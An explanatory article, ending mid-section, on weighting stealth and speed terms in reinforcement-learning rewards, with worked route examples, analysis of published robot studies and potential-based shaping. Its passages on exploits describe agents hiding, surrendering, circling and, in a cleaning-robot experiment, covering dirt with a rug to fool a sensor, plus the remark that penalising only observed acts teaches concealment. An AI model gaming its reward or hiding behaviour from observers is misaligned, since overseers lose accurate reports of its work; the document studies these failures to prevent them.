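# Balancing stealth and speed in a reinforcement-learning reward: how weights decide behaviour and how summed objectives fail

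## Background: a task with two aims and a single reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, a program or robot that acts in some environment, through numerical rewards. The designer writes a rule that assigns numbers to events, rather than showing the agent what to do, and a learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour over many attempts to increase the total. For some tasks the rule is obvious. The reward for a program that trades shares, for example, can be its gains and losses. The rule is less obvious when the designer wants two things that conflict, as when an agent must reach a goal both quickly and unseen. The shortest route usually crosses open ground, and staying in cover usually takes longer. This problem arises in computer games with guards and hiding places, and in simulations where robots cross a space under observation.

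### States, actions, policies and returns

An episode is one attempt at the task, from the starting position until the agent reaches the goal or time runs out. In a stealth game, the state of the environment at each step consists of the positions of the character, the guards and the walls, and the direction each guard faces. The agent takes an action, such as moving one square north. The environment then changes to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number and may be negative. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, and it learns by changing that policy.

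The agent often sees only part of the state. In *HAVEN*, Chauhan, Conover and Bera (2025) trained the route-choosing part of a simulated robot that had to cross a 20-metre square scattered with obstacles while moving adversaries watched parts of it. Their simulator tracks every adversary's position and heading, but the robot's policy works from a short history of partial observations. The reward is one number per step whether the agent sees all of the state or only part of it.

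The return is the total reward over an episode, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks later rewards:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts for only about 0.35. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full, which works as long as every episode ends. The return also depends on chance, because guards may wander and the policy may choose actions at random. Algorithms therefore work with the expected return, the average over all the ways an episode could go. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

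### One number for two aims

The scheme depends on the return being a single number. From a fixed start, any two policies can then be ranked by expected return, though they may tie. If each episode instead produced separate totals for speed and stealth, one policy could be faster but less stealthy than another. The policies would then be only partially ordered, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, and choosing the best one would require information about priorities.

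Designers mostly supply that information by weighting the two terms and adding them:

R = w_p × progress + w_s × stealth

Here R is the reward at a single step. The progress term rewards the agent for nearing or reaching the goal, or penalises it for taking time. The stealth term penalises the agent when an observer sees it or could see it, or rewards it for staying in cover. The designer chooses the weights w_p and w_s, which are positive numbers. Scalarisation is any method of turning several objectives into one number. The weighted sum used here is called linear scalarisation.

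The weighted sum is popular because simple algebra turns a problem with two aims into an ordinary problem with one reward, so any standard algorithm can run on it unchanged. Let an episode have progress rewards p₁, p₂, … and stealth rewards s₁, s₂, …. Weighting and adding them at every step gives a total of (w_p p₁ + w_s s₁) + (w_p p₂ + w_s s₂) + …, which regroups to w_p(p₁ + p₂ + …) + w_s(s₁ + s₂ + …), the weighted sum of the two separate totals. The equality still holds with discounting, which multiplies both terms of a step by the same factor, and with averaging, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

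*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), which studies a much wider class of objectives, lists the weighted sum as a case equivalent to standard reinforcement learning. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many multi-objective algorithms still rely on a weighted sum (linear scalarisation) at their core, including some presented as constrained optimisation or as a search through a population of policies.

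Published stealth rewards have the same shape. At each step Chauhan and colleagues use

w_p × (distance gained towards the next waypoint) − w_e × (1 if exposed) − w_c × (1 if in collision) − w_t

and add bonuses for reaching a waypoint or the goal, and a separate amount if time runs out. The distance gained and the fixed charge w_t for each passing step both belong to the progress term. The piece with w_e is the stealth term. It charges for exposure, meaning time spent where an observer could see the agent, whether or not the observer notices. Detection is a different thing, the event in which an observer does notice.

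Some designers add reward terms without writing any weights, so the size of each term acts as its weight. *CoverNav* (2023), a study of robots that follow cover across rough outdoor terrain, adds five components, including the distance gained towards the goal and a component that steers the robot to objects it can hide behind or beneath. Coming too close to a cover object subtracts 1,000 from the reward, whereas a step towards the goal adds only the distance gained.

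### Can one number express the goal?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether a single reward can capture several aims. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) identified the conditions under which this holds. They start from preferences among histories (sequences of events an agent might experience) and among lotteries over those histories. They prove that a single reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can reproduce these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

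Four of the axioms come from classical expected utility theory. The designer must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the preferences must not form a cycle. A preference between two lotteries must stay the same when each is mixed, at the same odds, with a third (independence). For any outcome that lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two must be as good as the middle outcome (continuity). The fifth axiom concerns time. Roughly, putting the same event before two histories may weaken the preference between them, but only by a factor that depends on that event.

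Bowling and colleagues discuss a driverless taxi that should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Their theorem implies that a single reward can represent the taxi designer's preferences if those preferences obey the axioms, and the same holds for stealth and speed. But preferences that sound ordinary can violate the axioms. A designer who would accept no added chance of detection, however much time it saved, violates continuity, because even the smallest risk makes a gamble worse than a slow, certain escape, and no odds make the two equally good. A fixed ceiling on a second quantity, such as the chance of detection, can violate independence.

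*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks, no reward of the usual kind, computed from the current state and action, can express what the designer wants. Two rooms are enough to show the idea behind one example, which Bowling and colleagues retell. Each room has a left and a right door, and the designer accepts left then right, or right then left, but not the same side twice. A reward assigns one number to each of the four doors. The two acceptable plans together use every door once, and so do the two unacceptable plans, so both pairs have the same combined total. The acceptable plans therefore cannot both score higher than the other two. A reward can express this preference if the state also records which door was chosen first.

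In a related dispute over weighted sums, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies to David Silver and three co-authors, including Sutton, who had written that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They were right, for the algebraic reason above, but that doesn't settle whether the designer wants a weighted combination.

### The three-route example

Consider an agent that must cross a guarded yard in a game and has three routes. The figures are invented.

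| Route | Steps to the goal | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | 0.60 |
| Hedge | 16 | 0.35 |
| Tunnel | 24 | 0.05 |

The progress term is −1 for every step, and the stealth term is −1 if a guard detects the agent, which happens at most once in a run. Detection does not end the run, so the agent always arrives and the number of steps does not depend on the guards. Rewards are undiscounted unless stated otherwise. The expected return is then −10w_p − 0.60w_s for the open route, −16w_p − 0.35w_s for the hedge and −24w_p − 0.05w_s for the tunnel. Comparing these expressions gives the thresholds in the weights at which the route with the highest expected return changes.

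Some routes can be compared without weights. Suppose someone proposes a fourth route, along a ditch, that takes 20 steps with a 0.40 chance of detection. The hedge is both quicker and safer, so a designer who cares only about speed and stealth has no reason to choose the ditch. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other available policy is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. The ditch is therefore not Pareto-optimal, but the other three routes are, because among them every saving in steps comes with a higher chance of detection. The outcomes of all the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. If the agent must commit to one route, the front consists of three points, written as (steps, chance of detection): (10, 0.60), (16, 0.35) and (24, 0.05). Pareto-optimality does not rank these three routes.

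An agent that commits to a route follows a deterministic policy, in which each situation fixes the action. A randomised policy chooses the action by chance. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the open route and the tunnel, it takes 17 steps on average and guards detect it with probability 0.325. The hedge route takes one step fewer but is slightly riskier, so neither policy is better on both counts. Changing the odds moves the average outcome along the straight line between the outcomes of the two routes. The convex hull is the set of all outcomes obtainable by mixing policies in this way, including the outcomes of the individual policies.

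Half of the coin-tossing agent's runs, though, are quick and risky and the other half are slow and safe, so no single run is a compromise. This may not matter for a game character that makes the crossing thousands of times, but it matters a good deal in medicine, where Roijers and colleagues remark that tossing a coin over a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. They also recall a classical theorem that some deterministic policy is always optimal when the agent observes the full state and maximises one discounted sum of rewards. A designer who uses a weighted sum in that setting therefore never needs a randomised policy to reach the maximum.

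### Measurement, selection and training

Suppose the designer wants the agent to follow the hedge, but the agent trains on a weighted sum and runs straight across the open ground. To find the fault, the designer has to check whether the reward terms measure the intended aims, whether any weights give the hedge route the highest total reward, and whether training finds that route.

One of the reward terms may measure the wrong thing. For example, a stealth term that penalises closeness to a guard will penalise the open route too little if the guard there stands far off with a clear view. If the terms are sound, the weights may still favour the open route, in which case the agent has learned what the reward specified and the designer needs other weights, if any exist that give the hedge route the highest return. It is also possible that the hedge route already has the highest return and that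 training missed it, perhaps because the agent found the open route early and seldom tried anything else. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves theorems about the value of policies and leaves the effect of reward on learning to future work.

Designers usually tune rewards by trial and error, which blurs these distinctions. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) describe how designers assign rewards and penalties to events, run the algorithm, and revise the numbers until the resulting behaviour is acceptable. They call this "a semi-blind manual process". A designer who sees the agent in the open will probably raise the stealth weight, whatever the cause.

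Recording each aim separately helps explain an agent's behaviour. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has broken a vase because it did not swerve. If the robot has a single value function, the only explanation available is that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. With separate values, the designer could learn that swerving would have cut the chance of damaging the vase almost to zero but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%, and could then dispute either the estimate or the priority. For speed and stealth, the designer could record steps and detections, or steps and exposure. Chauhan and colleagues train on one sum but evaluate time to goal and cumulative exposure separately.

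Even with separate records, the designer cannot tell whether training is to blame without scoring the wanted behaviour under the same reward. If a run along the hedge earns a higher expected return than the policy the agent learned, training has failed. If it earns less, training may have worked, and the fault lies in the reward's weights or terms.

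## What the stealth and progress terms measure, and how agents exploit them

Designers measure stealth in several ways, and the choice can change which route earns the most reward even if the weights stay the same. In the three-route example, the stealth term is a single penalty at the first detection. A designer can instead penalize every step the agent spends exposed, or give a bonus for every step in or near cover.

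Progress terms usually combine a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for each step and a reward for getting closer. The goal bonus most closely matches what the designer wants, but an agent that has never reached the goal learns nothing from it. A reward for getting closer gives feedback from the first step. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a study of inspection robots, the robot gains reward when its straight-line distance to the inspection point falls and loses reward when that distance rises, with a small penalty for every step.

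Rewarding progress towards the goal does not by itself favour speed if the agent loses as much for a metre of retreat as it gains for a metre of advance. Every route that reaches the goal then earns the same undiscounted total, which equals the starting distance from the goal. A 12-metre crossing earns 12 whether the agent runs straight across or creeps round by the trees. The quick route earns more only if there is a step penalty, or if discounting shrinks later rewards and so acts as a hidden weight on time.

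### The formulas in three robot studies

*EnCoMP* (Hossain, Faridee and colleagues, 2024) is closely related to CoverNav and HAVEN. It trains a ground robot to cross outdoor terrain under cover, using about six hours of recorded driving rather than trial and error. The robot's maps divide the ground into cells, each with an estimated threat level and a cover density between 0 and 1. Cover density is the share of laser-scan points in the cell that belong to trees, buildings and other cover.

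| Study | Progress term | Stealth term |
|---|---|---|
| *CoverNav* | Distance gained towards the goal | A score for distance from the nearest cover object |
| Hossain and colleagues | λ_g × distance gained towards the goal | λ_c × cover density of the cells crossed, minus λ_t × threat level of the cells occupied |
| Chauhan and colleagues (HAVEN) | w_p × distance gained towards the next waypoint, minus w_t per step, plus bonuses for arriving | Minus w_e for each exposed step |

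Only HAVEN penalises the time taken. In the other two studies, the agent's incentive to hurry comes mostly from discounting, with a discount factor of 0.99 in CoverNav and 0.95 in EnCoMP.

CoverNav's stealth term depends only on the robot's distance from the nearest cover object, not on where observers are. Let w be the robot's shortest dimension. The term is −1,000 when the object is closer than 0.5w, the distance minus 0.5w when it is between 0.5w and 1.5w away, and 0 when it is farther. So between 0.5w and 1.5w, the score rises to a maximum of w as the robot moves away from the object, then drops to 0. A robot in full view in front of a tree earns as much as one hidden behind it at the same distance. The paper also describes its elevation term inconsistently, saying in one place that it promotes low altitude and in another that it encourages higher ground.

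HAVEN's exposure penalty comes much closer to measuring whether the robot stays unseen, because the simulator checks whether an observer has a line of sight to it. The measure is still coarse, since the penalty is the same for one distant observer as for three nearby ones. Neither Chauhan and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues report values for their weights, so a reader cannot work out how many extra steps either robot should take to avoid one exposed step.

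Chauhan and colleagues compared HAVEN with other planners in 100 random simulated layouts, with 50 runs in each. These are five of the nine rows in their results:

| Planner | Success | Collisions | Steps to goal | Exposed steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAVEN | 0.97 | 0.04 | 31.0 | 2.38 |
| HAVEN without memory | 0.90 | 0.20 | 39.8 | 4.20 |
| Greedy planner with an exposure cost | 0.90 | 0.22 | 38.3 | 2.60 |
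| Vector Field Histogram | 0.97 | 0.52 | 25.1 | 2.81 |
| Dynamic Window Approach | 0.84 | 0.40 | 15.3 | 17.23 |

The Dynamic Window Approach, a classical method that picks velocities a short distance ahead, was the fastest planner. It took half as many steps as HAVEN but was exposed for about seven times as long. The Vector Field Histogram, another classical method, took about six fewer steps than HAVEN with less than half a step of extra exposure, so HAVEN does not beat it on speed and stealth alone. However, the Vector Field Histogram collided in half its runs.

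These figures need some caution. The paper gives HAVEN's success rate as 99% in the text but 0.97 in the table. The fastest planner's average exposure is longer than its average time to the goal, which is impossible if both columns count the same steps over the same runs. The paper defines the collision rate as the share of runs that ended in a collision, yet the Vector Field Histogram's success and collision rates add up to 1.49.

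The results also don't show that HAVEN's reward caused its low exposure. The system removes waypoints in an observer's view before the policy chooses among them, and a hand-written controller steers the robot away from observers between waypoints. The version without memory kept both features. The comparison has no version without the exposure penalty, so it gives no estimate of how much that penalty contributed.

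Hossain and colleagues report exposure as a share of travel time, with a headline figure of 10.5%. This is a poor measure of stealth because a robot can lower it by lingering in cover. Three exposed steps are 20% of a 15-step run but 10% of a 30-step run, although observers had the same opportunity to notice the robot in both. Hossain and colleagues' robot was also faster than the methods it was compared with, so lingering does not explain the result. The choice of test matters more. The same method succeeded in 91% to 95% of Hossain and colleagues' outdoor trials but had a 42% success rate in Chauhan and colleagues' simulator.

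### Summed exposure and the chance of detection

Summing exposure over a route can rank routes wrongly even when exposure is recorded perfectly. Suppose that at each step an observer has some chance of noticing the agent, independently of the other steps. The sum of these chances is the expected number of detections. A designer who cares whether the agent is detected at all needs the chance of at least one detection, which is 1 minus the product of the chances of escaping notice at each step.

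| Route | Summed chance | Chance of ever being detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.651 |
| Three steps at 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.657 |
| One step at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.900 |

If the stealth term penalizes the sum of the steps' detection chances, the three-step route gets a smaller penalty than the ten-step route, although it is very slightly more likely to end in detection. The error is serious in the last row, where a single dash past a guard gets a smaller penalty than the ten cautious steps but is far more dangerous. The sum is close to the overall chance of detection when each step's chance is small. For example, ten steps at 0.01 add up to 0.1, and the overall chance is 0.096.

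For a fixed route, a designer can correct the ranking by making the penalty at each step −log(1 − p) instead of p. The chance of going undetected on the whole route is the product of the chances at each step, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalties add up to −log(chance of going undetected). With natural logarithms, the three routes have total penalties of 1.054, 1.070 and 2.303, which is the right order.

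This repair has limits. Discounting breaks the identity because it shrinks later charges relative to earlier ones. The total is also not proportional to the chance of detection. Raising that chance from 0.50 to 0.75 doubles the total, from 0.69 to 1.39. The total can again rank policies wrongly when the agent picks its route at random. An agent that tosses a coin between a perfectly safe route and one with a 0.9 chance of detection is detected 45% of the time, and its average charge is 1.15. A fixed route with a 0.60 chance of detection is riskier but has a lower charge, 0.92.

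The more general fix is to penalize only the first detection and add a flag to the state that records whether detection has happened. If each of ten steps has a 0.1 chance of detection, the chance that the first detection happens on step one is 0.1, on step two 0.09, on step three 0.081, and so on. These add up to 0.651, the chance of being detected at all. The expected undiscounted penalty is therefore exactly the chance of detection times the size of the penalty, for random routes as well as fixed ones. Without the flag, a reward computed from the current situation can't depend on whether a detection is the first or the fifth.

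The flag also affects behaviour after detection. Once a guard has noticed the agent, further exposure adds no penalty, so the best policy may be to leave cover and run. This makes sense if the first alarm does all the harm. If continued observation does further harm, the designer needs a penalty that continues. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025), which plans sensing missions in hostile areas, has separate weights for immediate exposure, for a level that fades after each exposure and for a running count. The planner updates the level and the count during the mission, so past exposure can affect the penalty for later actions.

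### Hiding and surrender

A reward can measure stealth and progress correctly and still be highest for behaviour the designer never wanted. For example, an agent that never leaves its hiding place is never detected, and whether this maximises its reward depends on the penalty for waiting. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the total discounted penalty for waiting forever is 0.1 + 0.099 + 0.098 + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

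Compare a crossing by the hedge, with its 16 steps and 0.35 chance of detection. Let the detection penalty be 50 points and the goal bonus 5. If the agent pays the expected penalty at the start, to keep the sum simple, the crossing earns

−0.35 × 50 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁶)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99¹⁶ × 5 ≈ −17.5 − 1.5 + 4.3 = −14.7

Hiding forever scores nearly five points more than the crossing. An agent that learns to stay put under this reward has learned correctly, and more training will not change its behaviour. Either raising the goal bonus from 5 to 11 or raising the step cost from 0.1 to 0.16 would make the crossing slightly better than hiding.

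A time limit can make the problem worse. If the episode stops after 100 steps, hiding loses the agent only 6.3 points. Designers therefore often add a penalty for running out of time, as Chauhan and colleagues do, but discounting weakens a penalty that arrives late. A timeout penalty of 50 after 100 steps raises the loss from hiding to about 25 points, which is enough to deter it. After 300 steps, the same penalty counts for only about 2.5 points and the total loss is about 12, so the agent should hide again.

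In *Sight Over Site*, running out of time carries the same penalty as a collision. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Navigation in Unknown Curved Tubular Conduit* (2025), a study of drones that fly through curved tubes, instead gives 10 for success, −10 for failure and −1 for a timeout. Counting only these final rewards, a drone that succeeds with probability q has an expected reward of 20q − 10 per attempt. This beats the −1 for waiting only if q exceeds 0.45, a high success rate for a drone that has just begun to learn. The study also gives rewards along the way, for alignment in the tube for example, and these may make flying more rewarding than waiting.

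The opposite problem is surrender, where the agent gets caught on purpose to end the episode early. Suppose detection ends the episode with a penalty of 10, each step adds a penalty of 1, and there is no goal bonus or discounting. The tunnel route takes 24 steps, for a total penalty of 24. Stepping in front of a guard straight away brings a penalty of only about 11. That is also better than the open route, which has an expected penalty of about 13 if any detection happens halfway across. The three-route example avoids this problem because detection does not end the run.

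Raising the detection penalty to 30 would remove the incentive to surrender, and the hedge would then have the lowest total penalty, about 24. But a higher detection penalty also makes hiding more attractive. The natural fix for hiding is a higher step penalty, which makes surrender more attractive. A larger goal bonus helps with both problems, because an agent that hides or surrenders doesn't collect it.

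### Loitering and circling

Rewarding cover differs from penalising exposure in its effect on episode length. A bonus of b for each covered step is the same as a penalty of b for each exposed step plus a bonus of b for every step. The extra bonus would make no difference if all episodes had the same length, but here the agent controls the length, so the bonus gives it a reason to prolong the episode. With a cover bonus of 0.5, a step penalty of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, every hidden step earns 0.4, and hiding forever earns a discounted total of 40, far more than a goal bonus of 5.

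The printed reward in *CoverNav* has this flaw, mainly because of a separate stability term rather than the cover term. The stability term, exp(−ψ²), where ψ is the robot's roll and pitch, gives 1 per step on level ground, even when the robot is parked. Episodes last up to 100 steps, so parking earns about 63 after discounting. The goal is at most 12 metres away, which limits the distance rewards to about 12. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the formula gives no bonus for it. A robot would therefore earn the most by driving most of the way and stopping just short of the goal.

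CoverNav's robots nevertheless reached the goal in 70% to 86% of trials, depending on the terrain. Training lasted only 100 episodes, and the learning algorithm may not have found the higher-reward behaviour. The paper also mentions normalising the final reward by the best cover and lowest visibility in the episode. This step could change the sum, but the paper gives no formula for it.

EnCoMP's cover reward may be exploitable in a similar way. A robot that shuttles between two cells of dense cover collects the bonus at every move, and with a discount factor of 0.95, collecting it forever is worth 20 times a single bonus. Whether this exceeds the reward for travelling depends on the missing weights. The training method offers some protection because it assigns low values to actions that are rare in the recorded data.

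Rewarding an agent for moving towards a goal can lead it to circle if it loses nothing for moving away. In the classic case, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), a simulated cyclist had to keep its balance and ride to a goal. Klassen's university slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen reduces the problem to a short chain of positions where every step gives a reward of −1 and every step towards the goal adds 3. One step forward and one step back then give a net reward of 1. The agent can repeat these steps indefinitely, so it gains more by doing so than by collecting a reward of 100 at the goal.

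Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the damage such a bonus does. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single gap in a line of wall or lava, and could see only a small area around itself. In one condition, it received a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal fell and no penalty when the distance rose. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could yield a discounted total of about 2, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal was worth less than 1.

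The distance terms in all three robot studies avoid the worst of this because they subtract reward when the robot retreats. HAVEN may have another loophole, because its policy chooses the waypoints and earns a bonus for each one it reaches. A tour of nearby waypoints might therefore earn more reward than a direct trip. Chauhan and colleagues write that their reward penalises revisits to earlier waypoints, but the printed formula contains no such term.

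### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that cannot create a profitable loop. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), the potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

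F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential. Conversely, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, any other kind of addition can change the optimal policy in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore needs to know something about the environment to be sure it is harmless.

The proof idea is a cancellation. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards are

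[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The terms for every later state cancel in the same way until the last, s_T, which leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final potential is 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the shaping preserves the ranking of policies. In Klassen's chain, a shaped step forward earns an extra 3 and a step back loses 3. The loop then earns nothing extra, and the agent still loses 1 for each step.

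The condition on the final potential matters in stealth tasks. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that ending episodes in states with arbitrary potential can alter the optimal policy, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires every terminal state to have a potential of zero. If a designer gives good hiding places a potential of 10, stops each episode after 100 steps and uses a discount factor of 0.99, an agent hiding at the end keeps about 3.7 points that an agent in the open does not get. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a slightly more general requirement, that whatever remains at the end of the sum must not depend on the agent's actions.

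The discount factor inside F also matters, but the robot studies leave it out of their distance terms. With EnCoMP's discount factor of 0.95, advancing one metre and then retreating one metre earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 of the reward for a metre of progress. Repeating this forever earns about as much as half a metre of progress. This gain is small, and a modest step penalty would outweigh it.

Shaping prevents circling if the distance reward takes this form. It also prevents loitering if the designer turns the cover bonus into a potential, so that the agent gains reward on entering cover and loses the same amount on leaving. Because these gains and losses cancel, a cover potential adds equally to the returns of the open route, the hedge and the tunnel, and does not affect which is best. If the designer wants stealth to influence the choice of route, the reward still needs an ordinary stealth term,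 such as a penalty for detection. Shaping can only help the agent learn what that term already favours.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster or safer learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials on the lava grid, one using the straight-line distance to the goal and the other the shortest walkable path. The path-based potential sped up learning, but the straight-line one had no clear benefit, presumably because it drew the agent towards the lava instead of the gap.

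Both potentials also increased deaths early in training. They were negative everywhere except at terminal states, where they had to be 0, so stepping into the lava earned an immediate reward. Halfway along, with the straight-line potential, that step earned about 0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards sum to the same total either way, and dying is never optimal, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate reward. With the larger field of view, 53% of early training episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 29% under the path-based one and 22.5% with no shaping. A stealth game in which detection ends the episode could similarly draw the agent towards the guards.

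The path-based potential also had an unexplained failure. In the version with a wall in place of lava, 3 of 10 agents with the smaller field of view got stuck in loops and never learned, while all 10 unshaped agents learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives at each step, even to a stationary agent. When they shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, 2 of 10 agents still failed.

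### Faults that shaping leaves in place

Shaping preserves the optimal policy even when that policy is bad. If hiding forever or surrendering has the highest return before shaping, it still has the highest return afterwards. Shaping also doesn't correct a stealth term that ranks routes wrongly.

In a game where the character can knock out guards, as in one published experiment with patrols, the stealth term also does not distinguish between slipping past a guard and eliminating the guard. Suppose a knockout on the hedge route takes six extra steps and reduces the chance of detection from 0.35 to zero. The knockout raises the return whenever 0.35w_s exceeds 6w_p, that is, when the stealth weight is more than about 17 times the progress weight. Increasing the stealth weight to make the agent more careful may therefore make it more violent. If the guards are supposed to survive, the designer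 has to build that into the reward or the rules of the game separately.

An agent can also score well on a measurement without achieving the aim behind it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) demonstrates this with a cleaning robot on a 5 × 5 grid that contains four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. It earns reward when a sensor's count of squares that do not look dirty rises. The count starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward, which the robot never receives, counts deliveries to the bin.

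After 500 training episodes, the robot reached a sensor reward of 23 and a true reward of 0, having covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. Osei had used potential-based shaping to guide the robot towards dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin. Consistent with the theorem, the shaping left the flawed objective unchanged. Earlier tests of two hand-written policies had already shown that the sensor reward barely distinguished covering dirt from delivering it. Over 20 random layouts, the policy that always covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and the one that always delivered it averaged 23.9.

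Osei then subtracted a fixed penalty of 2.0 each time the robot covered dirt, and again if it still held dirt when the episode ended. The retrained robot again reached 23 on the sensor, but this time it covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The penalty could work because the simulator registers every use of the rug, even when the sensor is fooled. A penalty that applies only to what an observer catches can teach an agent to hide the behaviour instead of avoiding it.

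The experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the second robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. Both robots trained on one fixed layout, and the final scores come from a single run of each. Osei describes the second robot as free of both tricks, but the paper records one penalised event in its final run. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have ended the episode holding a patch of dirt that the sensor had already counted as clean.

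## How a weight sets the exchange rate between time and risk

With undiscounted rewards, only the ratio of the two weights affects which route has the highest return. Dividing the three-route reward by w_p and reversing its sign gives a cost that the agent should minimise:

cost = steps + w × chance of detection

Here w stands for w_s/w_p. Each step adds 1 to the penalty and a detection that is certain adds w, so avoiding that detection is worth up to w extra steps. Smaller reductions in risk are worth proportionally fewer steps. With w = 25, cutting the chance of detection by 0.10 is worth 2.5 steps.

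### Thresholds in the three-route example

Taking the hedge instead of the open ground takes six more steps and lowers the chance of detection by 0.25, which is 6/0.25 = 24 steps per detection avoided. Taking the tunnel instead of the hedge takes another eight steps and lowers the chance by a further 0.30, which is 26.67 steps per detection avoided. The open route therefore scores best when w is below 24, the hedge when w is between 24 and 26.67, and the tunnel when w is above 26.67.

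| w | Open | Hedge | Tunnel | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.00 | 23.00 | 25.00 | Open |
| 24 | 24.40 | 24.40 | 25.20 | Open and hedge tie |
| 25 | 25.00 | 24.75 | 25.25 | Hedge |
| 26.67 | 26.00 | 25.33 | 25.33 | Hedge and tunnel tie |
| 30 | 28.00 | 26.50 | 25.50 | Tunnel |

Behaviour changes in jumps as w changes smoothly. Raising w from 23 to 27 cuts the chance of detection from 0.60 to 0.05, while raising it from 30 to 300 does not change behaviour. The hedge's advantage is at most 0.36 steps, which noise in training could easily hide. This maximum occurs at w ≈ 25.45, where the hedge has a total penalty of 24.91 and the other two routes tie at 25.27.

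Xu (2025) proves a general version of this in *The Policy Cliff*, a theoretical paper on training language models. If no single reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable return changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), but the best policy can change abruptly wherever two actions are nearly tied. In the yard, the lowest cost rises continuously, by 0.60 per unit of w, then 0.35, then 0.05, while the route changes abruptly.

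Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for choosing actions at random, removes the jumps but makes behaviour more random. Suppose the agent picks a route once, at w = 25, and the bonus has a weight of one step. It then takes the hedge 42% of the time, the open ground 33% and the tunnel 25%. These shares shift gradually as w changes, but at w = 25 the agent spends most of its runs on routes with a lower total reward than the hedge.

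A classic gridworld has the same kind of thresholds. In Gao's (2021) version in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, a robot on a 3 × 4 grid can leave through an exit worth +1 or one worth −1. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The designer changes only the reward per step. Since the exits differ by 2 points, dividing 2 by the step penalty gives the most extra steps worth taking to reach the better exit.

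| Reward per step | Steps worth spending for the better exit | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Fewer than 1.2 | Generally heads for the nearest exit, even the −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | 4.7 to 23.5 | Takes the shortest way to the +1 and risks slipping into the −1 |
| −0.04 | 50 | Keeps to the safer side, even where that is longer |
| −0.0221 to 0 | More than 90 | Takes no risk, even if it bumps into walls many times |
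| Above 0 | No limit | Never leaves |

Between thresholds the exact weight doesn't matter, and the thresholds are sometimes very far apart. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) covers simulated people performing tasks such as pointing and tracking. When the reward contained no penalty for effort, changing the distance weight across three orders of magnitude made hardly any difference. The remaining terms probably all favoured reaching the target, so there was nothing to trade off. Once the reward included an effort penalty, the balance mattered, and too large an effort weight made the simulated person fail the task.

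The hedge's range is narrow because 24 and 26.67 happen to be close. If the tunnel took 34 steps instead of 24, the hedge would be optimal for any w between 24 and 60.

### Weights that work on only one map

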